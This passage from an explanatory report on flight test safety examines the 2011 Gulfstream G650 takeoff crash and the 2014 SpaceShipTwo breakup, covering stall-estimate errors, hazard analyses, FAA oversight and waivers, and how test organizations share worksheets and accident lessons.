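A wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack near the ground than it does higher up. A wing pushes air down, and this downward flow slightly reduces the angle at which the wing meets the air. The ground limits the downward flow, so at a given angle of attack the wing produces more lift but is also closer to stalling. For the G650, the effect is negligible above about 100 feet.

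Gulfstream's engineers knew about this effect but underestimated it. They couldn't safely measure it by stalling a jet a few feet above the runway, so they relied on wind tunnel tests and experience, which suggested a reduction of 2 degrees. In March 2011, the engineer who led the takeoff tests cut that figure to 1.6 degrees after studying flight data. He apparently assumed that the wing's maximum lift was the same near the ground as at altitude. The NTSB found that technical publications disagreed about this. The G650's maximum lift was lower near the ground, and the true reduction was up to 3.25 degrees at the flap setting used in the accident.

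| Condition on the accident flight | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Predicted stall, far from the ground | 14.7 degrees |
| Predicted stall, near the ground | 13.1 degrees |
| Stall warning | 12.3 degrees |
| Actual stall | About 11.2 degrees |

The stall warning was a stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's control column. A marker on the pilots' displays showed the same threshold. Both indicated that the aircraft still had a margin before stalling when it had none.

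In March, the team had raised the angle of attack that triggered the stick shaker, the pilots' stall warning, because the shaker kept interrupting takeoffs and invalidating the tests. At the flap setting used in the accident, the threshold rose from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees. Even the old threshold would have been 0.4 degrees too high to warn the pilots before the stall.

### The last takeoff

The crew made 11 takeoffs on the morning of April 2, some with both engines and some with one idled. The jet was 4 to 12 knots too fast at 35 feet every time. On the eleventh, the pilot raised the nose to 9 degrees, held it there and then raised it further. The jet was 9 knots too fast, so he proposed repeating the test with a shorter pause.

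On the twelfth takeoff, the copilot idled the right engine at about 105 knots, and the pilot began to raise the nose at about 127 knots. This time he did not pause at 9 degrees. The right wing stalled about 0.2 seconds after the last wheels left the runway, and the jet rolled right.

The stick shaker started 1.7 seconds after the stall. The pilot correctly pushed the nose down and steered left, but the wingtip hit the runway less than half a second later. The shaker then stopped briefly, and the display indicated that the jet was below its stall angle, although the wing was still stalled. The NTSB considered the crew's response understandable.

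The jet slid off the runway and hit a concrete structure, which ruptured a fuel tank. The impact was survivable, and three of the four people aboard had left their seats, but smoke and fire killed all four.

The wingtip hit the ground about 2 seconds after the stall, so a call from the ground would have come too late. Someone would have had to stop the tests before that takeoff to prevent the crash.

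### Two earlier rolls

The people on board knew about the earlier rolls. The pilot had been flying the jet during the first, and the copilot during the second. The lead engineer had been on the test team for both.

| | Flight 88 | Flight 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 16, 2010 | March 14, 2011 |
| Test | Finding the lowest speed at which the jet can leave the ground | Takeoff with the right engine idled |
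| Roll | 8 degrees to the right | 8 degrees to the right |
| Explanation the team accepted | The pilot raised the nose too far | The jet was flying slightly sideways with its yaw damper off |
| Angle of stall, from later analysis | 11.6 degrees | 11 degrees |

The team repeated the maneuver immediately after flight 88, and it went well. They decided that a pilot should practice easier versions before attempting the hardest one, and Gulfstream added a similar precaution to the worksheet for that test. Later that month, the pilot showed colleagues data in which the angle of attack peaked at 11.5 degrees during the roll, below the predicted stall angle of 12.2 degrees. Nobody at the briefing considered whether the wing had stalled early.

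The pilot had raised the nose 3 degrees too far, which explained how the jet reached a steep angle but not why it rolled at an angle that was supposed to be safe.

The team came closer to identifying the cause after flight 132. While still in the cockpit, the pilots called the event a stall. The lead engineer was also worried about a stall, but the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees, and he believed the wing would not stall below 13. He and a senior test pilot therefore ruled out a stall and blamed the yaw damper, a system that reduces side-to-side swings of the nose, which the crew had turned off because of a software fault.

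They had used the prediction to reject the evidence against it. The margin was also smaller than they thought, because the 2-degree reduction that the safety review board had seen put the predicted stall at 12.2 degrees, not 13.

Gulfstream had investigated similar events more thoroughly on earlier jets. When a GIV stalled near the ground and scraped its wingtip on the runway, engineers found that it had stalled 2 degrees below its normal stall angle. Gulfstream's chief test pilot suggested that the company had paid more attention then because the FAA was involved in those flights. The G650 rolls also caused no damage, which made them easier to dismiss.

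### Changing the technique instead of the target

On February 11, 2011, two vice presidents learned that the G650 was consistently exceeding its V2 targets. Gulfstream's specialists thought that a different takeoff technique might help. Two days later, a crew in Birmingham, Alabama, tried pulling the control column harder and more abruptly. Their best attempt still exceeded the target by 3 knots, when only 2 were permitted, and needed a pull close to the legal limit of 75 pounds.

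The pilot that day suggested another solution, raising the target takeoff safety speed ("unless you make your V2 faster"), but the NTSB found no evidence that Gulfstream ever formally examined whether the target was wrong.

The test crews doubted that the FAA would accept the technique, because ordinary airline or business pilots would have to repeat it. On April 2, the pilot pulled more gently. The nose then rose more slowly, so he had to shorten the pause at 9 degrees to keep the speed down.

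A precaution made the target even harder to reach. About a week before the crash, the lead engineer reduced the initial nose angle from 10 to 9 degrees for takeoffs with less flap, partly to stay clear of the angles at which the jet had rolled. A jet with its nose lower needs more speed to leave the ground, but nobody raised the target speeds. Gulfstream's principal engineer for airplane performance later said this had given the pilot "an almost impossible task".

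The accident takeoff used that smaller flap setting, for which Gulfstream had made no runway guarantee at all.

### The warnings from the trailer

Five members of the test team watched from a trailer near the runway. One of them, a flight test engineer, twice told the crew that the nose was too high.

The first time, the nose reached 10.5 degrees, and she radioed that she thought the target was 9. The lead engineer, who was on board, confirmed the target, and the crew continued. Two takeoffs later, the nose reached 11 degrees about half a second after the jet left the ground. She said the pitch was "a little high". The pilot replied that they hadn't paused for long at 9 degrees because they were trying to capture V2. The jet crashed two takeoffs after that.

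At the briefing the day before, the lead engineer had told the team to abort a takeoff if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial part. But he did not put this limit on the test cards or say when it stopped applying. The nose had to rise above 11 degrees eventually for the jet to climb, so the crew could reasonably disagree about whether they had broken the limit.

The 11-degree limit probably couldn't have saved the crew on the last takeoff, because the jet passed that angle only about a tenth of a second before it stalled. It could have helped if the team had treated the earlier 11-degree reading as a reason to stop and study the data.

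Nobody in the trailer had the job of watching for safety limits and stopping the test. The engineer who raised the concern was subordinate to the lead engineer. The head of the airplane performance group was also in the trailer, but she was checking speeds and thought the lead engineer was monitoring the pitch. The lead engineer was both running the test and monitoring the flight control system, because the other engineer on board was new to these tests.

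### What the review board knew

Gulfstream's safety review board met on October 7, 2010, to discuss the takeoff tests. About 30 people attended, including managers, designers, test pilots and all four people who later died in the crash. The vice president of flight operations and the director of flight test chaired the meeting, and the lead engineer presented the tests and their hazards. The group had a lot of knowledge, but it was not a panel of outsiders like the one at Edwards.

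The worksheet for takeoffs with one engine idled rated the test high risk. It listed the hazards as leaving the runway and accidentally touching the ground, and gave them a low probability. It omitted a stall at low altitude and an uncommanded roll, although Gulfstream had experienced such events on earlier jets.

The high rating was correct but of limited use, because the worksheet listed ways an accident could end, such as leaving the runway or touching the ground, and did not list a stall. If it had, the board would have had a reason to ask how well anyone knew the stall angle and who would watch for it during a takeoff.

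The board never met again to consider the rolls, and the protection it had reviewed became weaker. At a meeting on March 24, 2011, engineers discussed the lead engineer's new stall estimate and the higher warning threshold, and agreed to keep the higher threshold. The vice president who co-chaired the safety board did not learn of either change until after the crash. Even the head of the performance group didn't realize that the higher threshold had cut the supposed margin before a stall from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. At Edwards, a change to an important precaution can send a safety plan back to independent reviewers and the approving commander.

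Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting flight-test events such as the two rolls. The director of flight test heard about the roll on flight 132 only a few days before the crash. The program's vice president and the senior vice president above him said they hadn't heard about either roll.

Gulfstream also had no flight test safety officer who might have passed on the news. It employed a chief safety officer from 2000 to 2002 but abolished the position because, according to the senior vice president, the officer did not have enough work.

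The lead engineer had too many duties. He planned the takeoff tests, ran them, analyzed the data and wrote the reports. A company manual from the 1990s had split these duties among different people, but Gulfstream no longer followed it. He finished drafting a report on the jet's lowest liftoff speeds about a week before the crash. Its data could have shown that the V2 targets were too low, but the performance group, which had calculated the targets, did not review the draft until a month after the crash.

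### The FAA's limited role

FAA staff attended the G650's safety review meetings, but Gulfstream did not need their agreement to fly its own developmental tests, which the FAA treats as the company's responsibility. The FAA did have authority over the next stage, certification testing, and would not authorize any group of certification tests until it agreed with all the risk assessments. The takeoff tests had not reached that stage.

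The FAA's Atlanta office worried about the schedule. Gulfstream had until September 28, 2011, to certify the jet under the rules that applied when its five-year application period began. If it took longer, it would have to meet newer rules as well. Gulfstream had also publicly promised certification by the third quarter of that year.

In July 2010, the FAA's Atlanta office asked Gulfstream to adjust the schedule to allow for delays in developing the aircraft's systems. Gulfstream produced a revised schedule in January 2011, which the FAA's project manager considered ambitious but not overly aggressive. The delays continued, and by March he was concerned about the revised schedule too.

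Later that month, Gulfstream asked to split the certification of stall speeds into two parts to save time. The FAA refused in a letter on March 31, complained about the "overly aggressive schedule" and advised the company to prepare for an extension. On April 1, Gulfstream presented a schedule under which the takeoff and landing tests would be ready for FAA review on April 23. The crash happened on April 2, before the company had formally answered the letter.

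The FAA could therefore refuse a shortcut in certification, but it couldn't make Gulfstream slow down its own tests. Its letters concerned the program as a whole and didn't mention a stall near the ground. A longer schedule would have helped only if someone had used the time to question the stall estimate or the V2 targets.

### Did the schedule cause the crash?

Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed to it. But it acknowledged that its "ambitious" schedule might have led to "a reluctance to challenge assumptions" and to point out strange behavior by the aircraft. This concedes much of the NTSB's argument that the company's procedures were too weak to keep schedule pressure from causing mistakes.

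Several employees described that pressure. The G650's lead flight test engineer said he had warned senior managers that the schedule left no room for problems, and that they had accepted the risk. The head of the performance group said there "just seemed to be pressure to continue tests". The director of flight sciences expected delays, but said managers avoided extending the schedule because "people would take it a little bit easier". The program's vice president, however, considered the schedule achievable.

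*Gulfstream G650 Accident Report*, a blog post by a Gulfstream pilot who read the investigation's entire public file, questions the emphasis on the schedule. He thinks performance guarantees created more pressure, because a manufacturer owes customers money if a jet falls short of them. He also argues that the warnings were much harder to interpret during testing than afterward.

The recordings from April 2 partly support his view. The crew did not seem to be rushing through the test cards, and the lead engineer said he had hoped to "just spend today just to get something we like". But the two pressures probably reinforced each other. The runway guarantee gave the team a reason to want a low V2, and the schedule made it harder to stop and find out whether that V2 was possible.

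Gulfstream later met its 6,000-foot takeoff guarantee to customers with higher takeoff speeds, helped by a 5 percent increase in engine thrust, so the dangerous V2 targets had been unnecessary.

In AVweb's *NTSB*, NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman says the "two prior close calls should have prompted a yellow flag". She placed much of the blame on Gulfstream's leadership. Relations between the NTSB and Gulfstream were already poor. *Flying* magazine reports that the agency had complained of missing evidence and combative lawyers, while Gulfstream's president maintained that the company had answered every request promptly.

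### What Gulfstream changed

Gulfstream suspended its takeoff and landing performance tests until December 2011. The G650 returned to other flight testing in late May, and the FAA certified it on September 7, 2012, about a year later than planned.

Gulfstream created the position of aviation safety officer. The officer reports directly to the company's president and can therefore bypass the managers of an aircraft program. Three safety managers, including one for flight testing, work under the officer. *Gulfstream's Party Submission on G650 Crash Published* (Thurber, 2012) reports that Gulfstream also told the NTSB it had held more frequent and more detailed safety review boards and given test teams more help from design engineers.

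Some of the technical changes dealt directly with the causes of the crash:

- Engineers now calculate takeoff speeds with a simulation of the whole maneuver, including the effect of the ground.
- The stall warning takes the jet's height into account.
- The revised worksheet lists a stall at low altitude and requires a margin of at least 1 degree between the warning and the predicted stall near the ground.
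- During takeoff tests, engineers compare the jet's behavior with a simulation as it flies. If the two differ and nobody can immediately find and fix the cause, testing stops until someone can explain it satisfactorily.

The last change matters most for the authority to stop a test, because a disagreement between test results and the simulation can halt testing even if the crew feels confident. Its effect still depends on who decides whether the explanation for the disagreement is satisfactory.

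The NTSB thought it was too early to judge the reforms. Gulfstream had shrunk its flight test department between earlier programs and had once eliminated its safety officer position, so the agency recommended an outside audit before the next major program. It also made recommendations to the wider industry. Gulfstream has since adapted an existing audit tool to the risks of flight testing.

### Would the Air Force's hold rule have prevented it?

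The Air Force Test Center's current rule puts test points on hold after an unexpected event until the approving official or someone more senior lets them resume. If Gulfstream had followed this rule, both rolls should have led to a hold, because the jet behaved worse than predicted and nobody fully understood why.

Before repeating the maneuver after flight 88, the crew would have needed an independent safety officer, which Gulfstream didn't have, and then a written account of the roll and its cause for independent reviewers to examine. The same would have applied after flight 132.

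Writing down the cause would have been especially useful after flight 132, because Gulfstream's staff disagreed about it. The lead engineer and the senior test pilot blamed the yaw damper. The director of flight test and the principal performance engineer thought the pilot had raised the nose too far, as on flight 88. Each group believed that the event was understood. An official who had to approve a single explanation might have noticed the disagreement.

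A reviewer with both records would also have seen that the airplane had twice rolled 8 degrees to the right soon after takeoff, at almost the same angle of attack. The yaw damper restriction dated from March, so it couldn't explain the November roll, but a stall at a lower angle of attack than predicted could explain both rolls. The NTSB concluded that data from the tests already flown, particularly those two flights, were enough to work out the true stall angle.

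But the rule could also have failed, because someone first has to recognize the event as unexpected. If the safety officer had accepted that flight 88 was a piloting mistake, the team might only have had to report it to the safety office, without a hold. The officer might well have believed an experienced crew, especially since the next attempt had gone smoothly.

Even a confirmed hold can end with only a hypothesis about the cause. The yaw damper was a plausible cause, with a known fault and an obvious repair. Reviewers who trusted the predicted stall angle would have had the same reason as the lead engineer to rule out a stall. The rule also gives preference to the original reviewers, who in this case had already seen the 2-degree estimate and had not objected.

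After flight 132, Gulfstream suspended takeoff tests with one engine idled until it had fixed the yaw damper. It lifted the restriction on March 18 and resumed those tests on April 2. The pause didn't help, because the yaw damper hadn't caused the roll.

The GIV team had a similar problem even though it took its first stall seriously. In an interview that the blog post quotes, the program's chief pilot recalled that the team stopped flying for a while, studied the data and lowered the angle at which an automatic system would push the nose down. Everyone was comfortable with the change, but about a week later he stalled near the ground again. The team then spent a month testing changes to the wing before finding one that worked.

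A hold on G650 testing would have been most useful if someone had made the team test its explanation before flying again. The US Naval Test Pilot School's 2000 manual advised stopping after an unexpected result until the team had both analyzed and explained it. Gulfstream had explained both rolls but had not done the analysis that would have shown its explanations were wrong.

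## The 2014 SpaceShipTwo breakup

SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane for tourists, needed an FAA permit for powered test flights, whereas Gulfstream didn't need the agency's agreement for its development flights. On October 31, 2014, SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California's Mojave Desert because the copilot moved a lever about 15 seconds too early. He died, and the pilot was badly hurt. More than a year before, FAA reviewers had noticed that the builder's hazard analysis didn't properly cover human error, but the agency's managers excused the company from correcting it.

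### A tail that folds upward

Scaled Composites, a company that develops experimental aircraft, built SpaceShipTwo for Virgin Galactic, which planned to carry six passengers at a time to the edge of space. A carrier aircraft would release the vehicle at about 50,000 feet. Its rocket motor would push it into a nearly vertical climb, and it would coast to about 360,000 feet before falling back.

The pilots would slow and steady the vehicle on the way down by tilting the rear third of the wing and the two tailbooms up by 60 degrees. Scaled called this movable section the feather. Its inventor, Burt Rutan, compared the descent to a badminton shuttlecock's, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight*.

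Air-powered actuators raised and lowered the feather, and separate locks held it down when it wasn't in use. As the vehicle approached the speed of sound, the air lifted the tail with more force than the actuators could resist, so the locks had to stay closed. Above that speed, the air pushed the tail down, which kept the feather in place without the locks.

The copilot had to open the locks during the climb, well before the crew needed the feather. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* (2015) explains that Scaled's engineers worried that a lock might jam. If the pilots found the jam too late, they would have to return from a great height with the feather down, which meant dangerous speeds, loads and heat. If they found it before Mach 1.8, they could shut down the motor and glide home.

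Scaled therefore had the copilot unlock the tail at Mach 1.4, safely above the speeds at which the air lifted it. A warning came on at Mach 1.5 if the copilot hadn't done so, and in simulator tests the vehicle took only about 2.7 seconds to go between the two speeds.

On SpaceShipOne, Scaled's earlier rocket plane, pilots had unlocked the feather just before raising it. The new procedure protected the crew from a jammed lock, but it gave the copilot a critical task in one of the busiest parts of the flight.

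### Thirteen seconds

The flight on October 31 was SpaceShipTwo's fourth under power and its first with a new fuel that gave more thrust. The team planned to run the motor for 38 seconds, nearly twice as long as before. Peter Siebold was the pilot and Michael Alsbury was the copilot. Less than two minutes before release, Siebold went over the steps aloud and ended with "feather unlock one point four".

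| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | The rocket motor starts |
| 7.8 | Alsbury calls out Mach 0.8, as planned |
| 9.3 | Alsbury says "unlocking" and moves the lever, at about Mach 0.82 |
| 10.4 | Sensors show both locks open |
| 11.5 | The feather starts to rise, although neither pilot has raised it |
| 13.0 | The vehicle starts to break up |
| 23 to 26 | The vehicle would have reached Mach 1.4 |

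A call from the control room would almost certainly have come too late, because the breakup began less than 4 seconds after Alsbury moved the lever to unlock the feather. Siebold, the pilot, didn't know that Alsbury had unlocked it. Scaled's procedure didn't have the pilot check the speed before the feather was unlocked, because he was too busy flying.

The nose pitched up at more than 9 g, according to SpaceRef, and the vehicle folded in half. The breakup threw Siebold out, still strapped to his seat. He unfastened his belt, passed out and regained consciousness when his parachute opened automatically at about 11,000 feet. Alsbury died strapped into the cockpit.

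Investigators never learned exactly why Alsbury moved the lever early. He made 112 simulator runs in the 12 weeks before the flight, and nobody reported that he unlocked early in any of them. Four days before the flight, he unlocked too late in the simulator, after the warning came on, and the team discussed it with him. The NTSB thinks he may have been anxious about missing the deadline, which would have forced the crew to abort the flight. The late simulator run could have added to that worry.

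Alsbury was also working from memory, under vibration and acceleration he had last felt 18 months earlier, on his only other powered flight in SpaceShipTwo. The motor burned too briefly on that flight for the crew to unlock the feather, so he had never unlocked it under rocket power.

### The error missing from the hazard analysis

Scaled's analysts had identified the kind of accident that occurred. They classed uncommanded movement of the feather during the climb as catastrophic, with "probable loss of aircraft" as the effect. They then drew up a fault tree, which works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

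The analysts assumed that the crew would open the locks at the right time. Under that assumption, the feather could move by itself only if the left and right actuator systems both failed. The analysts put the chance of this below one in a million, which met Scaled's limit, and concluded that the design needed no further precautions.

If the vehicle would be destroyed either when the copilot unlocks the feather at a dangerous speed or when both actuator systems fail, the total risk is about the sum of the two probabilities. Scaled in effect set the probability of the copilot's error at zero. Even if it were only 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the lowest rate that Arnold Engineering Development Complex gives for human error, the total risk would be a hundred times Scaled's limit, and more reliable actuators would hardly reduce it.

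Scaled considered human error only as a wrong response to some other failure. It took part of its method from FAA guidance for small airplanes, which lets analysts assume a crew will perform a task correctly if someone has evaluated the task and found it reasonable. Scaled's simulator couldn't reproduce the vibration and acceleration of a real climb. The planned speed for unlocking the feather had also risen from Mach 1.2 to 1.3 to 1.4 on successive flights. On an Edwards worksheet, "copilot unlocks the feather too early" would have been a cause that needed its own precaution.

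The cockpit design had the same gap. The crew got a warning if they unlocked the feather late and a message when they could safely lock it again after the descent, but no signal when it was safe to unlock. No device blocked the lever before then. Pilots had to move the lever sideways around a catch and then down, which made it hard to move by accident but didn't stop a pilot from deliberately moving it at the wrong time. The program manager told investigators that Scaled counted on the pilot "to do the right thing".

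Scaled relied instead on training, the weakest kind of precaution. The simulator didn't move, its lever took less force than the real one, and pilots practiced without the helmets, gloves and parachutes they wore in flight. The simulator also didn't model the effects of unlocking early, so a pilot who made that mistake in training wouldn't have seen that it would be fatal in flight.

Siebold told investigators it was "common knowledge" that the locks had to stay closed near the speed of sound. But the NTSB found only two documents involving the accident pilots that discussed the problem, an email from 2010 and a slide from 2011. Neither described early unlocking as catastrophic, and the pilots' handbook had no warning about it. The X-31 team had similarly left an important fact about airspeed out of its flight manual.

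A test flight had shown that the air could overpower the actuators. In September 2013, the crew deliberately flew near the edge of the permitted range with the feather unlocked. As the vehicle slowed through the speed of sound, the feather rose by about 0.8 degrees for less than a second. Although the motor had already stopped, the movement gave the team a reason to ask what would happen if the locks were open during the climb.

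Scaled held three flight readiness reviews in October 2014, partly to have "independent/outside sets of eyes" look for risks that the team had missed. Participants told the NTSB that they didn't discuss the feather, so the power to veto the flight would not have helped them.

### The permit and the waiver

Scaled needed an experimental permit from the FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation for its powered flights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required a company's hazard analysis to cover human and software errors as well as mechanical failures.

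| Date | FAA action |
|---|---|
| May 23, 2012 | Grants the permit |
| May 22, 2013 | Renews the permit |
| July 9, 2013 | Waives the human and software error requirements |
| May 21, 2014 | Renews the permit again, with a new waiver |
| October 14, 2014 | Approves changes to the vehicle, with another waiver |

After the first renewal, an FAA system safety engineer questioned Scaled's analysis, and a review team then concluded that the analysis didn't meet the rule. The team recommended that managers tell Scaled either to request a waiver or to supply the missing information. Instead, the managers issued a waiver that Scaled hadn't requested, without consulting its engineers or giving the company a chance to correct the analysis.

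The FAA later said that the gap raised no public safety issue, so the waiver was only "procedurally" necessary. Scaled had received its renewal without conditions and believed it fully complied with the rules. One of its engineers described the waiver as "a way to relieve responsibilities".

In its Federal Register notice (2013), the FAA gave reasons why the flights wouldn't endanger the public, but several of those reasons don't match what investigators later found.

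| What the FAA relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Scaled runs its simulator at 1.4 times normal speed | In every recorded team rehearsal for the accident flight, the climb ran at normal speed |
| Two chase planes watch for problems | One chase plane flew, and it couldn't go above 16,000 feet |
| One pilot can correct the other's error | Siebold didn't check the speed before Alsbury unlocked the feather |
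| Scaled changes only one parameter at a time | The flight had a new fuel, a longer burn and a higher unlocking speed |
| The test area is remote | The main wreckage fell inside it and hurt nobody on the ground |

The remote test area largely protected the public but not the crew. The wind carried one light fragment 27 miles to a golf course, which was in a zone that the vehicle's predicted impact point had to avoid.

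The reasoning behind the waiver was also partly circular. The FAA excused Scaled from analyzing human error in part because Scaled trained its pilots to avoid such errors. The agency hadn't established that the training was good enough, and it didn't check whether Scaled was carrying out the precautions in the waiver. Some FAA inspectors weren't familiar with the waiver's details.

FAA inspectors were in Scaled's control room during the accident flight. They could tell the company it was breaking a rule, but they couldn't cancel the launch. The agency assigned inspectors to individual launches, and the two on this flight hadn't been assigned to any of Scaled's earlier test flights.

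FAA engineers with questions about the vehicle had to send them through managers and a single contact. Managers filtered out questions that weren't directly about public safety, to reduce the burden on Scaled. One evaluator complained that the answers were "so washed out, it's not even what we asked for". Another described "political pressure" to issue permits, which the FAA was supposed to review within 120 days. NTSB chairman Christopher Hart told SpaceNews that the staff were under pressure from both the deadline and the difficulty of distinguishing between protecting the public and helping the mission succeed.

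The FAA might not have uncovered the danger even with unfiltered questions, because Scaled hadn't told it that early unlocking could be catastrophic. The FAA began its discussions with Scaled in 2010, after the company had designed and built the vehicle, so a major redesign would have been expensive. But a "wait to unlock" message, or a rule that both pilots confirm the speed, would probably have cost little.

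### Why crew safety was outside the FAA's main job

In 2004, Congress gave the new industry a "learning period" during which the FAA generally couldn't regulate the safety of people on board. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) aimed for "an acceptable level of safety to the general public" and required companies to inform those on board of the risks. Similarly, under the hazard analysis rule, a company must look for human errors but has to assess only the risk to the public and to property.

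The FAA may waive a permit requirement if the waiver serves the public interest and doesn't endanger the public, property, national security or foreign policy, a list that doesn't include crew safety. Under the FAA's *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018), a company that petitions for a waiver must address those same points, although the FAA can't waive the license or permit itself if a person will be on board. The agency also has a legal duty to promote commercial spaceflight, and it counted the economic benefits of space tourism in favor of Scaled's waiver.

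In practice, public safety and crew safety overlap. The pilots steer the vehicle away from towns, so a mistake that kills them can also endanger people below. For this reason the FAA has the authority to set rules for crew qualifications and training. The NTSB concluded that the line between protecting the public and ensuring a successful mission was "not always apparent".

The learning period was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times. It now runs until January 1, 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026). An exception covers design features and practices that have already caused a serious or fatal injury, or contributed to an event with a high risk of one. The FAA could therefore restrict a lever like SpaceShipTwo's after the crash, but generally not before an accident or a close call.

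In 2023, the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready to develop a new safety framework, and the research organization RAND recommended letting the learning period expire. An industry committee that the FAA convened disagreed in April 2025, finding no "urgent need for a new safety framework" while companies were still learning. Companies argue that premature rules could be badly designed, but the industry has been slow to write the voluntary standards that were meant to come first.

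Rules may take years even if Congress lets the period end. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that in 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years to publish a final rule. If the agency starts in 2028 and takes that long, the rule would be published around 2033.

The FAA is also changing how it protects people who are not involved in a flight. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*, reports that the agency has dropped a rolling limit on the risk debris poses to aircraft as launches become more frequent. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed changes to its rules on aborting rocket flights and on reentry risks, ahead of a wider overhaul of licensing planned for 2027.

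### The findings and the replies

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to foresee and guard against the possibility that one mistake by a crew member could destroy the vehicle. In its view, this failure made Alsbury's mistake possible. At the public hearing, board member Robert Sumwalt asked why anyone would accept a single point of failure in a person when they wouldn't accept one in a machine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Virgin Galactic crash* reports that Hart thought the company hadn't considered that its pilots might make this mistake, and didn't believe it had taken shortcuts.

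Scaled accepted the conclusions and added human factors expertise. Virgin Galactic's founder, Richard Branson, emphasized that the vehicle had performed "exactly as it should have". This is true in that the locks opened when Alsbury moved the lever, but the design let him open them at a speed that would destroy the vehicle.

The NTSB made eight recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it wanted the agency to check that companies had identified every crew task that could be catastrophic if done wrongly or at the wrong time, and that they were following the precautions in their waivers. It also wanted the FAA to let its engineers talk directly to companies and to assign inspectors to companies instead of individual launches. An FAA spokesman said the agency took the findings seriously and would respond in detail within 90 days.

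Virgin Galactic took over the test program and fitted the next SpaceShipTwo with a device that blocks the lever during critical parts of the flight. The device leaves the lever free if it fails, and the crew can override it, because a feather that won't unlock is also dangerous. The company added a warning to the handbook and now has one pilot call for each safety-critical action and the other respond.

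### What a regulator adds if it protects only third parties

The FAA can stop flights to protect people who are not on board. In 2021, it halted SpaceShipTwo flights after the vehicle dropped below its permitted altitude while returning from space. Virgin Galactic said nobody on board had been in danger, but a vehicle outside its permitted airspace can endanger other aircraft.

This power is valuable because people on the ground and in passing aircraft haven't agreed to the risk and have no say in the test. But a company can meet much of the requirement by flying over empty desert, and the more remote the test area, the less reason the regulator has to ask about pilot error.

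No outside body was responsible for examining the risk to SpaceShipTwo's crew before a flight. At Edwards, a safety review board does this, separately from the range safety officer, who protects the public. The NTSB can examine crew safety, but only after an accident. The NTSB and FAA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) sets out how the two agencies divide commercial space investigations. There are reasonable arguments for leaving the crew's safety to the company. Test pilots knowingly accept risk, and the company understands its vehicle better than the FAA does. A regulator that had to approve every crew procedure would also need many more experts and might slow testing considerably.

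A limited review can also give false reassurance. Scaled took its unconditional renewal as a sign that its hazard analysis was adequate, so it had less reason to look at the analysis again.

The limits of the law don't fully excuse the waiver. An FAA rule already required Scaled to analyze human error, and more than 15 months before the crash the agency's reviewers had found that the analysis was missing. Managers could have insisted on it without claiming any new power over crew safety. Once the motor was running, Alsbury had only three planned tasks, two callouts and unlocking the feather, so a list of possible crew errors would very likely have included unlocking it too early. Scaled might still have relied on training, but its pilots would have been more likely to see in writing that the mistake could kill them.

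## How flight test organizations share hazard analyses and accident lessons

Gulfstream's worksheet left out a stall just after takeoff, and Scaled's fault tree left out a copilot who unlocks the tail too early. A review board is more likely to notice such gaps if its members know what went wrong when other teams ran similar tests. Many of those teams work for competitors, and most of their sharing is voluntary.

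### The committee and its workshops

The main forum for sharing hazard analyses and accident lessons is the Flight Test Safety Committee, a group of volunteers. FTSA's *Flight Test Safety* dates it to November 1994, when members of the test pilots' society, the flight test engineers' society and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics formed it. The test pilots already held a yearly symposium, but Rod Huete, a former chief of safety at Edwards who helped start the committee, recalls that it didn't focus enough on safety.

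The committee held its first workshop in 1996 and has since held at least one in most years. Huete counted 153 registrants for the workshop where he told this story. The committee also publishes a newsletter, a podcast and recommended practices, and brings the test pilot schools together to compare the dangers they face.

The committee's directors come from competing companies. In 2014 they included employees of Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier and Gulfstream, along with staff from the FAA and NASA. The committee can't fine a company or ground an aircraft, which probably makes people more willing to talk, but it also can't require them to.

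### A shared library of worksheets

NASA opened the Flight Test Safety Database to the flight test community on April 16, 2007. A team planning a test could look up the maneuver and read the hazard worksheets that others had written for it. The founders had also wanted to include accident lessons, but too much of the material was proprietary. That account comes from an audience member, apparently Huete, who spoke after a 2024 workshop talk by Addison Tower, the FAA's flight test safety officer.

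Neither NASA nor the committee seems to have published how many worksheets or users there are. Contributions seem to have come slowly. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 23-11* (2023), a contributor describes asking for worksheets on electric aircraft. People mostly liked the idea, but the first worksheet arrived only after he approached the president of the engineers' society directly. Tower has heard from companies that have hundreds of worksheets but nobody with time to remove company secrets from them.

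The database then went offline for a while. Rogerson (2026), who chairs the committee, explains in *FTSW Chair Update* that it didn't meet the cybersecurity requirements of the NASA system that hosted it and couldn't be upgraded. Rogerson dates the shutdown to about the end of 2024, although Tower was already complaining in spring 2024 that the database didn't work.

The worksheets became available again in 2026 through a search tool called Safety Net, which uses a large language model. The model searches only material the committee has chosen and shows the original document so engineers can judge its relevance. Rogerson acknowledges in *Safety Net THA Tool Is Online* that the tool currently holds only the worksheets from the old database. The committee plans to accept new ones later.

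The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Guidelines for Use* warns that the tool may produce made-up information and that its data exclude anything confidential, classified or specific to a program. A team can use a general worksheet to remember that a jet might stall near the ground, but not to learn how much earlier than predicted a competitor's wing stalled.

Edwards Air Force Base stores old test packages on internal sites that outside companies can't search. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *The US Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2023) requires the laboratory's safety offices to submit lessons to an internal database by the end of each year, including unexpected events and things that went well. The offices must leave out privileged safety information, such as statements witnesses give investigators on the promise that the military will use them only to prevent accidents. This promise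 makes it easier for pilots to admit mistakes, but it also keeps their admissions out of the database.

The laboratory also requires its safety staff to tell the people who will use the equipment in service about the hazards in a test plan. The V-22 program office, by contrast, had not told its units the results of its gearbox assessments.

### FAA Order 4040.26

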